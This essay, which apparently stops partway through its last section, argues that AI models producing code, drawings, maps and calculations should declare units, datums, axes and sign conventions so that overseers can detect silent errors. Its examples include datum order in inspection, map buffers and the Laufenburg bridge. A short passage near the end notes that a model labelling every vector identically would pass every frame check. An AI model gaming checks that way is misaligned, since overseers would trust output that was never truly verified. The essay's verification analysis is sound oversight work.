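# Explicit Reference Frames as a Requirement for Checkable AI Technical Output

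## What a reference frame is and why checking needs one

A reference frame is the information a reader needs to interpret a number in technical work: its unit, the origin it is measured from, the axes, the sign convention and, where they matter, a date or a baseline. Engineers put this information on drawings, and surveyors print it in the margins of maps. AI models now also produce technical artifacts (code, drawings, solid models, datasets, calculations and derivations), and somebody has to decide whether to accept each one. One proposal for making that decision easier is to require the model to declare its frame before it produces the artifact. The question is whether these declarations make the model's errors detectable.

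Suppose a model's flood plan gives the top of a wall a height of 12.40, with no unit or zero level, and a surveyor measures it at 3.78 metres above mean sea level. The plan is wrong by 8.62 metres if 12.40 means metres above mean sea level, but right to the centimetre if it means feet above mean sea level. If it means metres above a bolt in the floor of the pumping station, the surveyor cannot tell whether it is right without first finding the height of the bolt. JCGM's *quantity value*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines a value as "number and reference together". By that definition, 12.40 alone is not yet a value, so the surveyor cannot check it.

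In symbols, let x be the stated number and v_F the true value expressed in frame F. The error is then

e_F = x − v_F.

Unless F is stated before the measurement, each frame that a reader could reasonably assume gives its own error, and anyone defending the plan can afterward choose the frame with the smallest error.

### The parts of a frame

A unit is a quantity, adopted by convention, with which people compare other quantities of the same kind. For example, 12.40 m is 12.40 times the metre. A dimension is coarser because it does not depend on the unit, so metres and feet share the dimension of length. ISO's *Quantities and units* points out that torque and energy have the same dimension although they are different kinds of quantity, and that a dimension does not show whether a quantity has a direction.

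The origin is the point where the count starts. A kelvin and a degree Celsius are the same size, but 20 °C is 293.15 K because the two scales start in different places. The axes are the directions the numbers run along, in a set order. Two people can agree on the unit and origin and still swap the axes. The coordinates 51.5, −0.1 are in London if latitude comes first and in the Indian Ocean if longitude does.

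A sign convention defines which direction along an axis is positive. A seabed at 12.40 on an axis that points down is at −12.40 on one that points up. The CF Conventions, a metadata standard for climate and forecast data, require files to label a vertical axis as positive "up" or "down" unless it uses units of pressure, because readers cannot always infer the direction from the unit.

A datum is the physical feature or agreed surface from which people measure positions or heights. The origin is a zero on an abstract axis, and the datum ties that zero to something in the world. British map heights, as Ordnance Survey's *Types of coordinates* explains, count from the average sea level at the Newlyn tide gauge in Cornwall between 1915 and 1921. Since a datum is a convention, it can be unsuitable but never mistaken. Ordnance Survey's *We need a datum* places the errors in the network of measured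 points that makes the datum usable on the ground. (Ordnance Survey calls that network a terrestrial reference frame, a narrower use of the phrase, and notes that most land surveyors loosely say "datum" for both.)

A baseline is the value, period or system that a reported change is relative to. "Thirty per cent faster" needs a baseline, namely the older program and the machine it ran on. A datum, by contrast, fixes where a measurement starts.

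Heights show how much can hang on one unstated choice. A satellite receiver gives height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical surface that roughly fits the Earth. Heights in the everyday sense count from the geoid, a surface that is level everywhere. Ordnance Survey relates the two by

H = h + N,

where H is the height above the ellipsoid, h the height above the geoid and N the separation between the surfaces at that place. Suppose N is 50 m. A receiver's 12.40 m then belongs to a point 37.60 m below the geoid. One point can even have a greater ellipsoid height than another and lie downhill from it. The guide's advice is never to give a geoid height without naming the geoid model, and it adds that some authors use the letters H and h the other way round, so the formula itself depends on a convention.

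Ordnance Survey's *What is position?* also includes a statement of likely error in what a position means. A checker needs this too, because whether a measured 3.78 m agrees with a stated 12.4 feet (3.7795 m) depends on the tolerance.

### Declared, fixed and implicit frames

A reader can learn the frame in two ways. The author can declare it with the artifact, as the CF Conventions require for height and depth. The file must state the unit, and there is no default. Alternatively, a standard can fix one frame in advance for everybody. *The GeoJSON Format* (Butler, 2016) does this for a common type of map file. Every GeoJSON file uses the same coordinate reference system, which is the datum, axes and units that give map coordinates their meaning. Longitude and latitude are in decimal degrees on the WGS 84 datum, and an optional third number is the height in metres above or below the WGS 84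 ellipsoid.

The 2008 version of the format let files declare other coordinate systems. Butler removed the option because it had caused trouble when files passed between programs. Software that reads GeoJSON generally cannot look up an unfamiliar coordinate system, so a declaration is useful only to a reader who can interpret it. Demand for declared frames continued, and OGC, a standards body for geographic data, has worked on an extension of GeoJSON that lets a file name its own system again.

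Fixed frames hold only if the writer complied with them. Somebody who copies 12.40 from an Ordnance Survey map into the third position of a GeoJSON file gets a valid file with a height that is wrong by N, and nothing in the file shows the error. Fixed frames also change. Switzerland adopted a new zero level for its heights in the early twentieth century, and according to swisstopo (2024), the national mapping office, heights on the older Siegfried Map are 3.26 m above the official ones. A point at 412.40 m on the old map has an official height of 409.14 m. The new level spread slowly in civil engineering and construction and often led to mistakes, so a frame sometimes needs a date.

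If nobody declares a frame and no standard fixes one, each reader assumes one from habit. In 2003 the two halves of a new Rhine bridge at Laufenburg, on the border between Germany and Switzerland, met with a height difference of 54 centimetres. The Local's *The bridges of a meddlesome canton* (2010) attributes the mismatch to the Germans measuring height from the North Sea and the Swiss from the Mediterranean. The builders had to lower the German side. Converting between national systems also requires a declared sign convention. BKG's *Height differences between the official height systems*, a German reference map for such conversions, tells readers to add the quoted value to heights in the first country to get heights in the second. A reader who subtracts it instead ends up twice as far off as one who makes no correction.

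### Overseers and silent errors

The overseer is the person or program that decides whether to accept an artifact. An engineer who signs a drawing, for example, can visit the site and ask what the client meant, while a reviewer of a paper usually has only the document. An automated checker can compare only what is written in a form it can parse. A second AI model does not have that limit, but it may share the tendencies of the model that produced the artifact.

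No overseer on this list is reliable alone. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an AI agent that left a term out of an equation because its source paper had omitted it. Adversarial human review and extensive testing found the error, which automated checks alone had missed. Checkers can also reject good work. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) found 262 defects in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, and 192 of them caused the benchmark to fail correct solutions. In 33 cases the reference answer itself was wrong in its method, sign or symmetry, including one with the wrong sign for a rotation, so the frame behind the overseer's answer key has to be checked too.

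Declarations matter most for silent errors, in which an artifact runs and looks finished but is wrong, with no warning. These errors are common. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 220 requests to three models, which wrote input files for MOOSE, an open-source platform for physical simulation. Between 41% and 60% of the inputs that ran departed from the expert's specification. In a subset that the team solved numerically, 56 of the 63 inputs that departed from the specification gave a solution more than 1% off, compared with 6 of the 48 that passed every check. Most of the departures were errors such as wrong coefficients or boundary conditions, and the team's checker does not assess the coordinate system, so the figures measure silent errors in general rather than frame errors.

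Rawat and Flek (2026) come closer to addressing reference frames in *Plausible but Wrong*. They tested CMBAgent, an AI agent for astrophysics, and found that its main failure on single-pass tasks was writing valid code that produced plausible but inaccurate output. They separately flagged curves with the right shape but the wrong amplitude, an error typical of a missed unit conversion or normalisation. They could do this only because they had a correct curve to compare with, which an ordinary user would not have had.

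A crash stops the work near the fault and leaves a message, but after a silent error, people and programs keep building on the result. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific tools that AI agents use and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in the interfaces to outside services and 25 in the wrapper code around them, before ending up in results that looked valid. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 incidents in one agent system in daily operation, where internal errors came out as fluent false statements and some failures went unnoticed for weeks. Neither paper measures how much extra work a silent error causes. It seems likely to cause more than a crash, because every step taken before the error is noticed may need redoing.

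Better models do not obviously shrink the problem. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) tested models on writing quantum solvers and found that weaker models mostly fail to produce code that runs, while the difficulty for stronger ones is making the code scientifically correct. There is also more to check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers for errors less than 24 hours after publishing them in a single release of AI-written mathematics.

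### The argument in four premises

The case for requiring declarations comes down to four premises.

1. Without a frame an artifact has several readings, so an outsider cannot define its errors.
2. A declaration gives a checker something to compare the artifact with.
3. The declaration is true of the artifact and does not repeat its mistake.
4. The overseer makes the comparison and acts on it.

The first premise is close to a matter of definition, but it has limits. Someone who does not know the frame can still see that a column of figures does not add up, or that a wall's top is lower than its foot, but cannot tell that 12.40 should have been 3.78. The premise also does not favour declarations over fixed frames. A client who asks for "metres above Newlyn" has already removed the ambiguity, and a declaration then adds evidence of whether the model registered the instruction.

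The usefulness of the second premise depends on the checker. Stating that the flood plan is in metres lets a surveyor find its 8.62 m error, but a program with no measurement of the wall can only test whether the plan's numbers are consistent with each other when read as metres.

The third premise is the riskiest with AI models, because the same model usually writes both the declaration and the artifact. If it mistakes the pumping-station bolt for sea level, it may declare sea level and calculate from sea level, and the two will agree despite the mistake. Song and colleagues saw the effect of such misreadings when they had models write a contract, a machine-checkable list of the conditions the simulation had to meet, and then checked each model's code against its own contract. GPT-5.4 mini's repaired code scored worse than the original in 35 cases. In 28 of them, removing a supposed violation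 of the contract introduced new departures from what the expert wanted. When the team used the expert's specification instead, the resulting reports led to better results than the model's self-check for all four models tested.

The last premise concerns behaviour. A declaration that nobody reads, or that a reviewer reads and waves through, leaves the outcome as it was.

### Errors made, detectable and detected

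A requirement to declare frames could have three effects. The model might make fewer errors, because stating the frame forces it to settle on one. More of its errors might become detectable, meaning that a check exists which would expose them. And overseers might actually detect more. If e is the share of artifacts with an error, d the share of those errors that are detectable, and r the share of detectable errors that overseers find and act on, then the share of artifacts that go into use with an error is

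e(1 − dr).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 artifacts are wrong; the other values in this example are also invented. If d, the share of errors that can be found, is 0.2, and r, the share of those that overseers catch, is 0.5, then overseers catch 20 errors and miss 180. If declarations raise d to 0.8, overseers catch 80 and miss 120. If d is 0.8 but overseers never make the comparison, r is zero and they miss all 200, although 160 could have been found. A trial that counts only the errors left at the end cannot separate these effects, because a fall in the error rate e can produce the same total as a rise in d or r.

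The MOOSE experiments roughly measure each one. Writing a contract first did not visibly reduce errors. Of GPT-5.4's runnable inputs, 59% were wrong without a contract and 57% with one, but the comparison is loose because the second set also went through an automatic clean-up. Detectability was high once the specification was right. When Song and colleagues altered the physics in the experts' inputs, their checker flagged 1,286 of 1,313 alterations and accepted none. An overseer who checked only whether the models' code ran would have accepted every wrong input that ran.

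## Datums in engineering drawings and maps

Mechanical drawings and maps offer a good test of the first premise, that an outsider cannot define an artifact's errors without its frame. Both fields required a declared frame long before AI models produced drawings or maps. A drawing that limits a hole's position must name the surfaces the inspector measures from, and map coordinates must come with a coordinate reference system. These rules are precise enough that one can change only one part of the frame and work out whether the artifact would still be judged the same way.

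### How a drawing holds a part still

A loose part has six degrees of freedom: it can slide along three axes and turn about each of them. An inspector has to remove all six before measuring where a hole is, and the drawing has to specify how. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets out the United States rules in its Y14.5 standard, and ISO 5459 is the international counterpart for datums. *A Geometric Approach to Establishment of Datum Reference Frames* explains that a tolerance on location or orientation must name the datum features, the order in which to use them and any relations between them. For features such as pins and holes, it may also need a material condition, which is the size, within the permitted range, at which the tolerance applies.

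Drawing standards distinguish between a datum feature and a datum. The datum feature is the real surface, including its imperfections, and the datum is the perfect plane, axis or point that the inspector derives from it. For example, a rectangular plate might have as its datum features the bottom face (A), a long edge (B) and a short edge (C), in that order.

1. The inspector rests face A on a flat table, which it touches at three points. The plate can no longer move up or down, or tip about either horizontal axis. A is the primary datum and removes three degrees of freedom.
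2. Keeping A on the table, the inspector pushes edge B against a straight fence, which it touches at two points. The plate can no longer move toward the fence or turn on the table. B is the secondary datum and removes two.
3. Keeping both of those contacts, the inspector slides the plate along the fence until edge C touches a stop at one point. C is the tertiary datum and removes the last one.

The three planes of the table, fence and stop make up the datum reference frame. They are at exact right angles to each other, though the plate's own edges may be slightly out of square. Hexagon describes the same sequence in a manual for its measuring software, and treats three names for the idealised table and fence as roughly equivalent: "datum simulators" in the 2009 edition of Y14.5, "true geometric counterparts" in the 2018 edition and "associated datum features" in ISO 5459.

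On the drawing, this information appears in a row of small boxes beside the hole, with the tolerance first and then the datum letters in order. McCaleb (1999), in *A Conceptual Data Model of Datum Systems*, shows one part with two such rows. With the order A, B, C, edge B has two points of contact and edge C has one. The order A, C, B swaps these numbers and gives a different frame. The letters "A-B" in a single box combine two features, in either order, into one datum, while A and B in separate boxes are ranked.

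McCaleb wanted design, manufacturing and inspection programs to be able to exchange this information, so the model stores each datum's rank explicitly. It also forbids using a datum feature twice in the same frame. A program can enforce that rule without measuring the part, but it cannot determine from the datum letters alone whether B should have come before C.

### One plate, two verdicts

Suppose edge B is 100 mm long, edge C is 40 mm long, and they meet at 90.2 degrees instead of 90. The drawing specifies a hole 20 mm from C and 35 mm from B, with a position tolerance of 0.4 mm diameter, so the hole's centre may be up to 0.2 mm from its target in any direction.

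With the order A, B, C, edge B lies flat along its fence. The inspector finds the hole at exactly 20.00 and 35.00 mm and accepts the plate.

With the order A, C, B, edge C lies flat instead. That turns the plate by 0.2 degrees, and edge B now touches its stop only at the far end, about 80 mm along from the hole. The plate has pivoted away from the stop, so the hole is farther from B by

80 mm × sin 0.2° ≈ 0.28 mm.

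It moves sideways by less than 0.02 mm because it sits almost level with the end of edge C, where the plate touched its stop in the first setup.

| Order of datums | Distance from C | Distance from B | Distance from target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20.00 mm | 35.00 mm | 0.00 mm | Pass |
| A, C, B | 19.98 mm | 35.28 mm | 0.28 mm | Fail |

A hole drilled 0.28 mm too close to B would instead fail in the first order and pass in the second. The shift grows with distance from the point of contact. At 0.2 degrees, a perfectly placed hole falls outside this tolerance if it is more than about 57 mm from that point.

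This example clearly supports the first premise. The hole hasn't changed and both inspectors measured correctly, but neither verdict is right until the designer specifies which edge takes precedence. That choice usually depends on how the plate fits the parts around it. If edge B bolts against a rail, B should come before C.

The premise does not apply to every tolerance on the drawing, though. *A Geometric Approach* separates tolerances on location and orientation from tolerances on size and form, which "float" in space and need no datum. If a hole should be 8.0 mm wide but measures 8.3 mm, it is wrong whichever edge is the primary datum, and the inspector needs only the unit to check it.

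In a computer model of the plate, the edges meet at exactly 90 degrees, so both datum orders give identical coordinates. A program that compares an AI-generated solid model with the requested dimensions would therefore pass it with either order. The wrong order has no effect until a workshop makes the plate, because its real edges won't be exactly square. Before then, only someone who knows how the part will be mounted is likely to notice the mistake.

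The boxes also leave out part of the reference frame because the standard supplies it. Dimensions under Y14.5 apply at 20 °C unless the drawing gives another temperature. A 100 mm aluminium plate grows by roughly 0.02 mm when it warms by 10 °C, which is a small part of a 0.4 mm tolerance but most of a 0.025 mm one.

The standard's edition may matter too. A granite table touches a rough face at its high points, while a scanner records thousands of points and software fits a plane to them, which can give a slightly different datum. Shakarji and Srinivasan (2018), in *Toward a New Mathematical Definition of Datums in Standards*, report that digital manufacturing had led both the ASME and the ISO committees to re-examine what a datum is. They wanted any new definition to work with both traditional and digital measurement, and expected this to require some compromise.

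### What map coordinates depend on

Maps must also account for the Earth's curvature. swisstopo's *FAQ* (2024) describes the parts of a coordinate system. A reference system, or horizontal datum, sets the size, shape and position of an ellipsoid. A projection then turns the ellipsoid's curved surface into a flat grid, which always distorts something. The Swiss grid projects onto a cylinder that touches the globe at the old observatory in Bern. A network of measured points ties the grid to the ground, and heights need a separate vertical datum.

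Most software refers to the whole bundle by an EPSG code, a number from a public registry that oil-industry surveyors started. EPSG:26986 is the grid for mainland Massachusetts in metres, and EPSG:2249 is the same grid in US survey feet.

Suppose a city office asks an AI model to find every home within 1 km of a clinic in Boston, at 42.36 degrees north. The usual method is to draw a buffer, a zone that extends a set distance around a point. Because the coordinates are in degrees, the model converts 1 km to 0.01 degree. This looks reasonable because Butler gives the sixth decimal place of a degree as about 10 cm, which would make 0.01 degree about 1 km.

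The conversion works only in one direction. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, so 0.01 degree is 1.1 km north to south. Lines of longitude converge toward the poles, so a degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude. In Boston, 0.01 degree east to west is

0.01 × 111 km × cos 42.36° ≈ 0.82 km.

The buffer is therefore an ellipse. It excludes a home 900 m east of the clinic and includes one 1,050 m north of it. Its area is only about 9% smaller than the correct circle's, so the total number of homes would look plausible. GeoContra, a system for checking AI-written map code against contracts, is meant to catch silent errors like this.

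Changing the coordinate system changes what the same instruction covers:

| Coordinate system | Buffer distance in the code | Reach on the ground in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| WGS 84, degrees (EPSG:4326) | 0.01 | 1.1 km north to south, 0.8 km east to west |
| Web Mercator, metres (EPSG:3857) | 1,000 | About 740 m |
| Massachusetts mainland, feet (EPSG:2249) | 1,000 | About 305 m |
| Massachusetts mainland, metres (EPSG:26986) | 1,000 | About 1,000 m |

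To check a distance taken from map coordinates, a checker needs to know the projection as well as the unit. Web Mercator, the projection behind most online maps, uses metres, but it stretches distances away from the equator. At Boston's latitude, 1,000 Web Mercator metres cover about 740 metres on the ground.

Declaring the coordinate system makes these errors easy to find. If the data is declared as EPSG:4326, a program can flag any buffer distance in degrees without any information about Boston. Without the declaration, it could probably still infer degrees from the size of the numbers, but it would have more difficulty telling the two Massachusetts grids apart.

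Coordinates also need a stated axis order. Butler shows that "geo" links, a standard way to write a location as a web-style address, put latitude first, while GeoJSON puts longitude first. Swapping Boston's coordinates moves it to Antarctica. A simple range check catches such swaps only for some locations. It would miss Boston's because −71.06 is a possible latitude, but it would catch Tokyo's because 139.7 is not.

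When Switzerland renewed its survey in the 1990s, the new measurements gave slightly different coordinates for the same places. To prevent mix-ups, swisstopo renamed the axes from y (east) and x (north) to E and N. It also changed the coordinates of the observatory in Bern from 600,000 and 200,000 to 2,600,000 and 1,200,000. A Swiss coordinate of 2,610,170 can only be a new easting, so a program can detect a mixed-up file from the numbers alone, which few other reference frames allow.

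### Heights and the Laufenburg bridge

National height systems take their zero levels from different seas and different years, so the same point has a different height in each. The Zugspitze, a mountain on the German-Austrian border, is 2,962.08 m high in the German system and 2,962.33 m in the Austrian one, according to *D-A-CH-Geoid and European Alps Geoid*, a web page from Germany's mapping agency, BKG. *The same sea level for everyone* (2021), a release from the Technical University of Munich, gives a much larger gap between Germany and Belgium. Germany's zero level is 2.33 m above Belgium's, which is based on low water at Ostend. A point at 10.00 m in German heights is therefore at 12.33 m in Belgian ones. It is easy to subtract the difference by mistake, because the system with the lower zero gives the higher number.

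The two halves of the new Rhine bridge at Laufenburg were 54 cm apart in height, probably because somebody applied a correction in the wrong direction. The best account, *Laufenburg, eine geteilte Stadt, die zusammengehört* (2016), appeared in Schweizer Gemeinde, the journal of Swiss municipalities. It says that the German and Swiss zero levels differed by 27 cm and that the correction went the wrong way, presumably because a plus had become a minus. The Local instead says that the Germans did not know that the Swiss measured from a different sea.

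The arithmetic favours the Swiss journal. Builders who ignored a difference of 27 cm would have ended up with a gap of 27 cm. Reversing the correction doubles it. With Swiss heights larger than German ones by 0.27 m,

H_Swiss = H_German + 0.27 m.

Suppose the plans put the road at a Swiss height of 320.27 m (an invented figure). The German crew should have built to 320.00 m. By adding 0.27 m instead of subtracting it, they would have built to 320.54 m, 54 cm too high. This fits The Local's report that the builders had to lower the German side.

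The site managers found the gap in their last routine check before Christmas 2003. The Munich release says they noticed it just in time, but the site engineer said crews had already concreted two stages. The bridge opened a year later, and Schweizer Gemeinde notes that the road still rises slightly toward the middle.

If the Swiss account is right, the engineers of the Laufenburg bridge knew both countries' datums and the difference between them, and the bridge still came out wrong. The error is often blamed instead on the two countries failing to compare datums. Mars Climate Orbiter was similarly lost in 1999 although its interface specification named the units. Each half of the bridge could have matched its own drawings, so the error showed only when somebody measured across the river. Because the datums were known, that measurement could also identify the cause. The gap was 54 cm, exactly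 twice the known difference, which indicated that the correction had been applied in the wrong direction.

A short worked example might have prevented the mistake. BKG gives one for Bad Säckingen, a town near Laufenburg, where the same point is at 300.48 m in German heights and 300.79 m in Swiss ones. A reader can see from these values that the difference is 31 cm and which way to correct, without interpreting a sentence about signs. BKG explains that the familiar 27 cm belongs to an older German height system, so an engineer who used it with today's German heights would be 4 cm off even with the right sign. The difference also varies along the border, and BKG's *Online height transformation in the border areas of Germany, Austria and Switzerland* gives about 32 cm near Basel and 36 cm near Schaffhausen.

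A complete declaration of a height would be longer than most people expect. In *Neues Schweizer Höhensystem*, a study for the Swiss mapping agency, Willi, Schlatter and colleagues (2022) write that a height system has to define, among other things, the gravity potential at zero height, the type of height, the treatment of tides and whether to model the slow movement of the ground. The choice between two common ways of treating tides shifts heights in Switzerland by 5 to 6 cm. A point's official Swiss height also depends partly on the route the surveyors took to reach it.

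How much of the reference frame a drawing or map should declare depends on the tolerance. A flood plan rarely needs a full description. If a wall may be 20 cm too high or too low, naming the country's official height system is enough, and the plan need not mention tides. A 5 cm difference between height references does matter for a tunnel whose two ends must meet within a centimetre or two.

### Fixing one frame for everybody

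Instead of having each file declare its frame, a format can fix one for all files. GeoJSON did this in 2016 by dropping "crs", an optional field in which a file could name its coordinate system. In *Drop all CRS?* (2016), a message to the group revising the format, one participant wanted to drop every system except the default but doubted that the group would agree. Even people who wanted a single frame could misidentify it. The participant had to correct a suggestion that the default was EPSG:4326, when it was actually CRS84, which has the same datum and also uses degrees but puts longitude first.

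Since Butler's standard came out that August, a file cannot be missing its declaration, and a program can immediately reject some errors, such as Swiss grid coordinates in the millions, which cannot be degrees.

A fixed order of numbers also helps readers identify the area a box covers, because the same four numbers can define two different boxes. Butler describes a box around part of Fiji, which straddles the 180-degree meridian, with the numbers 177, −20, −178 and −16. In the order west, south, east, north, the box spans 5 degrees of longitude. If a program puts the smaller longitude first, the box covers the other 355 degrees.

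In *RFC 65*, a proposal for updating the widely used map-conversion library GDAL, Gillies counts the removal of the "crs" field among the most significant changes. Whoever writes the file must now convert data from any other coordinate system first, and an error in the conversion leaves no trace in the finished file. The fixed frame also doesn't catch swapped coordinates that put Boston in Antarctica, because both numbers are still in range.

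Fixing the frame also loses information. GeoJSON cannot express how uncertain a position is, so a checker cannot tell from the coordinates whether a 2 m discrepancy matters. Its degrees are poorly suited to measuring distances, which makes the careless Boston buffer an easy mistake with a GeoJSON file. Authors can add their own fields, such as a note about the original coordinate system, but Butler warns that software support for them varies and that the standard sets no rules for processing them. Such a note may help a person without affecting the program that draws the map.

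Butler allows one exception. If everyone involved has agreed in advance, they may use another system "without risk of data being misinterpreted". That holds within the group, but anyone outside it who later receives the file will read it as WGS 84, because nothing in the file indicates otherwise. OGC's extension keeps the declaration, and so does OASIS's *Remove reference to obsolete GeoJSON document*. This correction to a standard for exchanging data between web services refers to the 2016 format but keeps an optional field for an EPSG code.

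It can be hard to get everyone to use one reference frame for heights. Geodesists designed the International Height Reference System to replace national sea levels, and it helped China and Nepal agree in 2020 that Mount Everest is 8,848.86 m high. But national systems remain in everyday use, and BKG notes that Austria and Switzerland have kept their older official heights although more rigorous ones exist. Willi and colleagues explain that Swiss surveyors began publishing these heights in 1915 as provisional figures, because builders could not wait for the full survey. By the time the surveyors finished measuring in about 1927, railways, waterworks and land registries had adopted the figures so widely that Switzerland gave up on replacing them.

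A fixed frame suits AI-generated files that many programs will read, since the overseer's software can apply the same tests to all of them. If the model converted the data from another frame, it also needs to declare the original one. For example, if a model converts a Swiss survey to GeoJSON, the client could require it to name the original coordinate system and give the coordinates of one official survey point before and after the conversion. The overseer could then find a wrong sign or a swapped axis by looking up that point and repeating the calculation, without checking the whole file.

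## Which errors a declared unit or frame exposes

A declared unit or frame gives a checker something to compare the artifact with. A program that checks code or a calculation usually has no measurements, so it compares declarations with each other. If one line of code declares a distance in metres and the next adds it to a number declared in centimetres, the program can report a conflict without knowing either distance. The program misses errors that leave all the declarations consistent.

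### How a checker follows units through a calculation

Scientists have long checked equations by hand in this way, which they call dimensional analysis. McKeever (2022), whose research is on building such checks into programming languages, describes the bookkeeping. Each quantity has a list of exponents, one for each base dimension. If the only dimensions are length, mass and time, a speed is (1, 0, −1), because it is a length divided by a time, and a duration is (0, 0, 1). There are two main rules:

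- A program may add or subtract two quantities only if their lists are identical, and the result keeps the same list.
- Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing them subtracts the exponents.

Speed times duration therefore has exponents (1, 0, −1) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0), which is a length, so the program can add the product to a distance but cannot add the speed itself. The program doesn't need the actual values to check this, so it can do so before anyone runs the calculation.

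Dimensions do not specify scale, however. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit error in ArduPilot, open-source software for flying drones. One function predicted how far a drone would be from an obstacle after a given time. It took positions in centimetres and speeds in metres per second, and subtracted speed times time from the difference in position without converting either. Suppose the drone and obstacle are 1,000 cm apart in height and approach each other at 2 m/s. After 4 seconds the gap is 10 − 8 = 2 m, but the function gives (1,000 − 8) / 100 = 9.92 m. A check of dimensions would miss this error because 1,000 cm and 8 m are both lengths.

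The SA4U checker gives each unit a scale as well as exponents. It stores the scale as a power of ten (0 for a metre, −2 for a centimetre) and adds the powers when the code multiplies two quantities. In the ArduPilot function, the difference in position has a scale of −2 and speed times time has a scale of 0, so subtracting one from the other is an error.

For quantities with an arbitrary zero, such as temperatures in degrees Celsius, a checker must also distinguish points on the scale from differences between points. Subtracting two points that share an origin gives a difference, and adding a difference to a point gives another point. If the origins differ, the subtraction still gives a number in the right unit. For example, subtracting a height above the geoid from a height above the ellipsoid gives an answer in metres, but it is off by the separation N between the two surfaces, and a checker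 can detect the error only from the declared datums.

Adding two quantities can be an error even when they have the same unit and origin. Dimensional analysis lets a program add a torque to an energy, for example, because the two share a dimension. McKeever attaches a name to a quantity, such as "torque" or "work", to prevent this. Two named quantities can be added only if their names match. If only one has a name, the sum takes that name. Without this second rule, a programmer could add an unnamed quantity to a torque, lose the name, and then add the result to an energy.

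Multiplication is harder to check because the product is a new kind of quantity and the checker cannot tell which kind. McKeever's rules leave the product unnamed, and an unnamed result can go into a variable of any name. For example, the kinetic energy of a spinning turbine is ½Iω², where I is its moment of inertia and ω its angular velocity. If a programmer instead writes ½I/t², where t is how long a torque has acted on the turbine, the answer is wrong but has the right units, and the rules accept it. McKeever therefore recommends putting each such formula in a function that accepts only the right kinds of quantity, here a moment of inertia and an angular velocity, so that the checker would reject the duration.

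### A wind that unit checking misses

Suppose a craft points north and moves forward through the air at 10 m/s. Its software stores this velocity in body axes, as (10 forward, 0 right). A wind blows toward the north at 3 m/s, and the weather service gives it in map axes, as (0 east, 3 north). To find the velocity over the ground, the software adds the first numbers together and then the second numbers:

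(10, 0) + (0, 3) = (10, 3), a speed of √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4 m/s.

But forward is north for this craft, so its velocity in map axes is (0 east, 10 north). The correct sum is

(0, 10) + (0, 3) = (0, 13), a speed of 13 m/s.

The wrong speed is plausible and off by 20%, but the position error is proportionally much larger. After ten minutes the craft is 7.8 km north of where it started, but the software places it 6 km east and 1.8 km north, about 8.5 km from its real position.

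Both inputs are velocities in metres per second, so checks of dimension, unit and kind of quantity all pass. A test flight might pass too, because when the craft points east, forward is east, and adding the velocities without converting them to the same frame gives the right answer.

A frame label exposes the error whichever way the craft points. *Manifold Geometry with Fast Automatic Derivatives and Coordinate Frame Semantics Checking* (2018) presents wave_geometry, a programming library for robotics that makes these labels part of each variable's type. A vector has three labels, for the point where it starts, the point where it ends and the axes that its numbers refer to. A rotation has two, for the axes it converts from and the axes it converts to. The main rules are:

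- A program can add two vectors only if they use the same axes and one ends where the other starts.
- Reversing a vector swaps its start and end.
- A rotation applies only to a vector in the axes it converts from, and the result is in the axes it converts to.
- Inverting a rotation swaps its two labels.
- To move a position into another frame, the program first rotates it and then adds the vector between the two origins.

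In the wind example, the first rule blocks the addition because one vector is in body axes and the other in map axes. The programmer has to insert a rotation from body to map axes. If the craft's heading is ψ, measured clockwise from north, that rotation is

east = forward × sin ψ + right × cos ψ
north = forward × cos ψ − right × sin ψ.

With ψ = 0, 10 forward becomes 10 north. The rule about starts and ends also applies to wind. The air's velocity relative to the ground plus the craft's velocity relative to the air equals the craft's velocity relative to the ground. If the software already had the craft's velocity relative to the ground and tried to add the wind again, the labels would break the rule and the checker would reject the sum.

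The library also catches a rotation applied backward. In the paper's example, a robot has a landmark's position in its camera's axes and needs it in its body's axes, but the stored rotation goes from body to camera. Without frame labels, a programmer who forgot to invert the rotation would get a wrong position. With the library, the program does not compile because the labels do not match.

Checking the labels does not verify the numbers inside the rotation. If the software uses a heading of 90 degrees when the craft points north, every label still matches, but the answer is wrong.

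Whether a frame checker would have caught the probable sign error at the Laufenburg bridge depends on how the error was made. If an engineer had taken the correction of +0.27 m, labelled "German to Swiss", and added it to a Swiss height, the checker would have rejected the calculation. If the engineer had instead entered +0.27 m under the label "Swiss to German", the checker would have accepted it.

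### Which declaration exposes which error

The table lists the minimum an author must declare for a checker to find each kind of error. It assumes that both conflicting quantities have declarations and that the calculation combines or compares them at some point.

| Error | Example | Weakest declaration that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Adding a speed to a distance | Dimension |
| Unit scale | Subtracting metres from centimetres | Unit |
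| Origin | Subtracting a geoid height from an ellipsoid height | Datum |
| Axes | Adding a forward-right velocity to an east-north one | Axes |
| Sign | Adding a depth, positive down, to a height, positive up | Positive direction |
| Kind of quantity | Adding a torque to an energy | Name of the quantity |
| Wrong formula with the right units | Leaving the ½ out of a kinetic energy | None |
| Wrong value in the right frame | Typing 14.20 m for a wall of 12.40 m | None |
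| One wrong frame used throughout | Measuring every height from a bolt and calling it sea level | None |

Declaring a unit or frame does not expose the last three errors, because they create no conflict within the calculation. Finding them requires outside information, such as a measurement, a second derivation or a survey point of known height. A declaration still helps a reader who has such information. If a flood wall's height is given as 1,240 with no unit, the reader may assume millimetres, but if it is given as 1,240 m, anyone who knows how high flood walls are can see the error.

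A wrong label is easy to overlook when it is used consistently. McKeever's turbine function computes a kinetic energy but labels the result as torque. The checker accepts the assignment because the receiving variable is also labelled as torque. In wave_geometry, every rule holds even if all the labels are identical or no labels are set. An AI model that labelled every vector "world" would therefore pass every check, including the one on the wind calculation. A requirement to declare frames has to rule this out, for example by fixing in advance which labels the wind data and the craft's sensors must have.

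### What checkers have found in existing code

Most programming languages store a length and a temperature as the same kind of number, so existing code declares few units and even fewer frames. A checker has to get the missing ones from another source.

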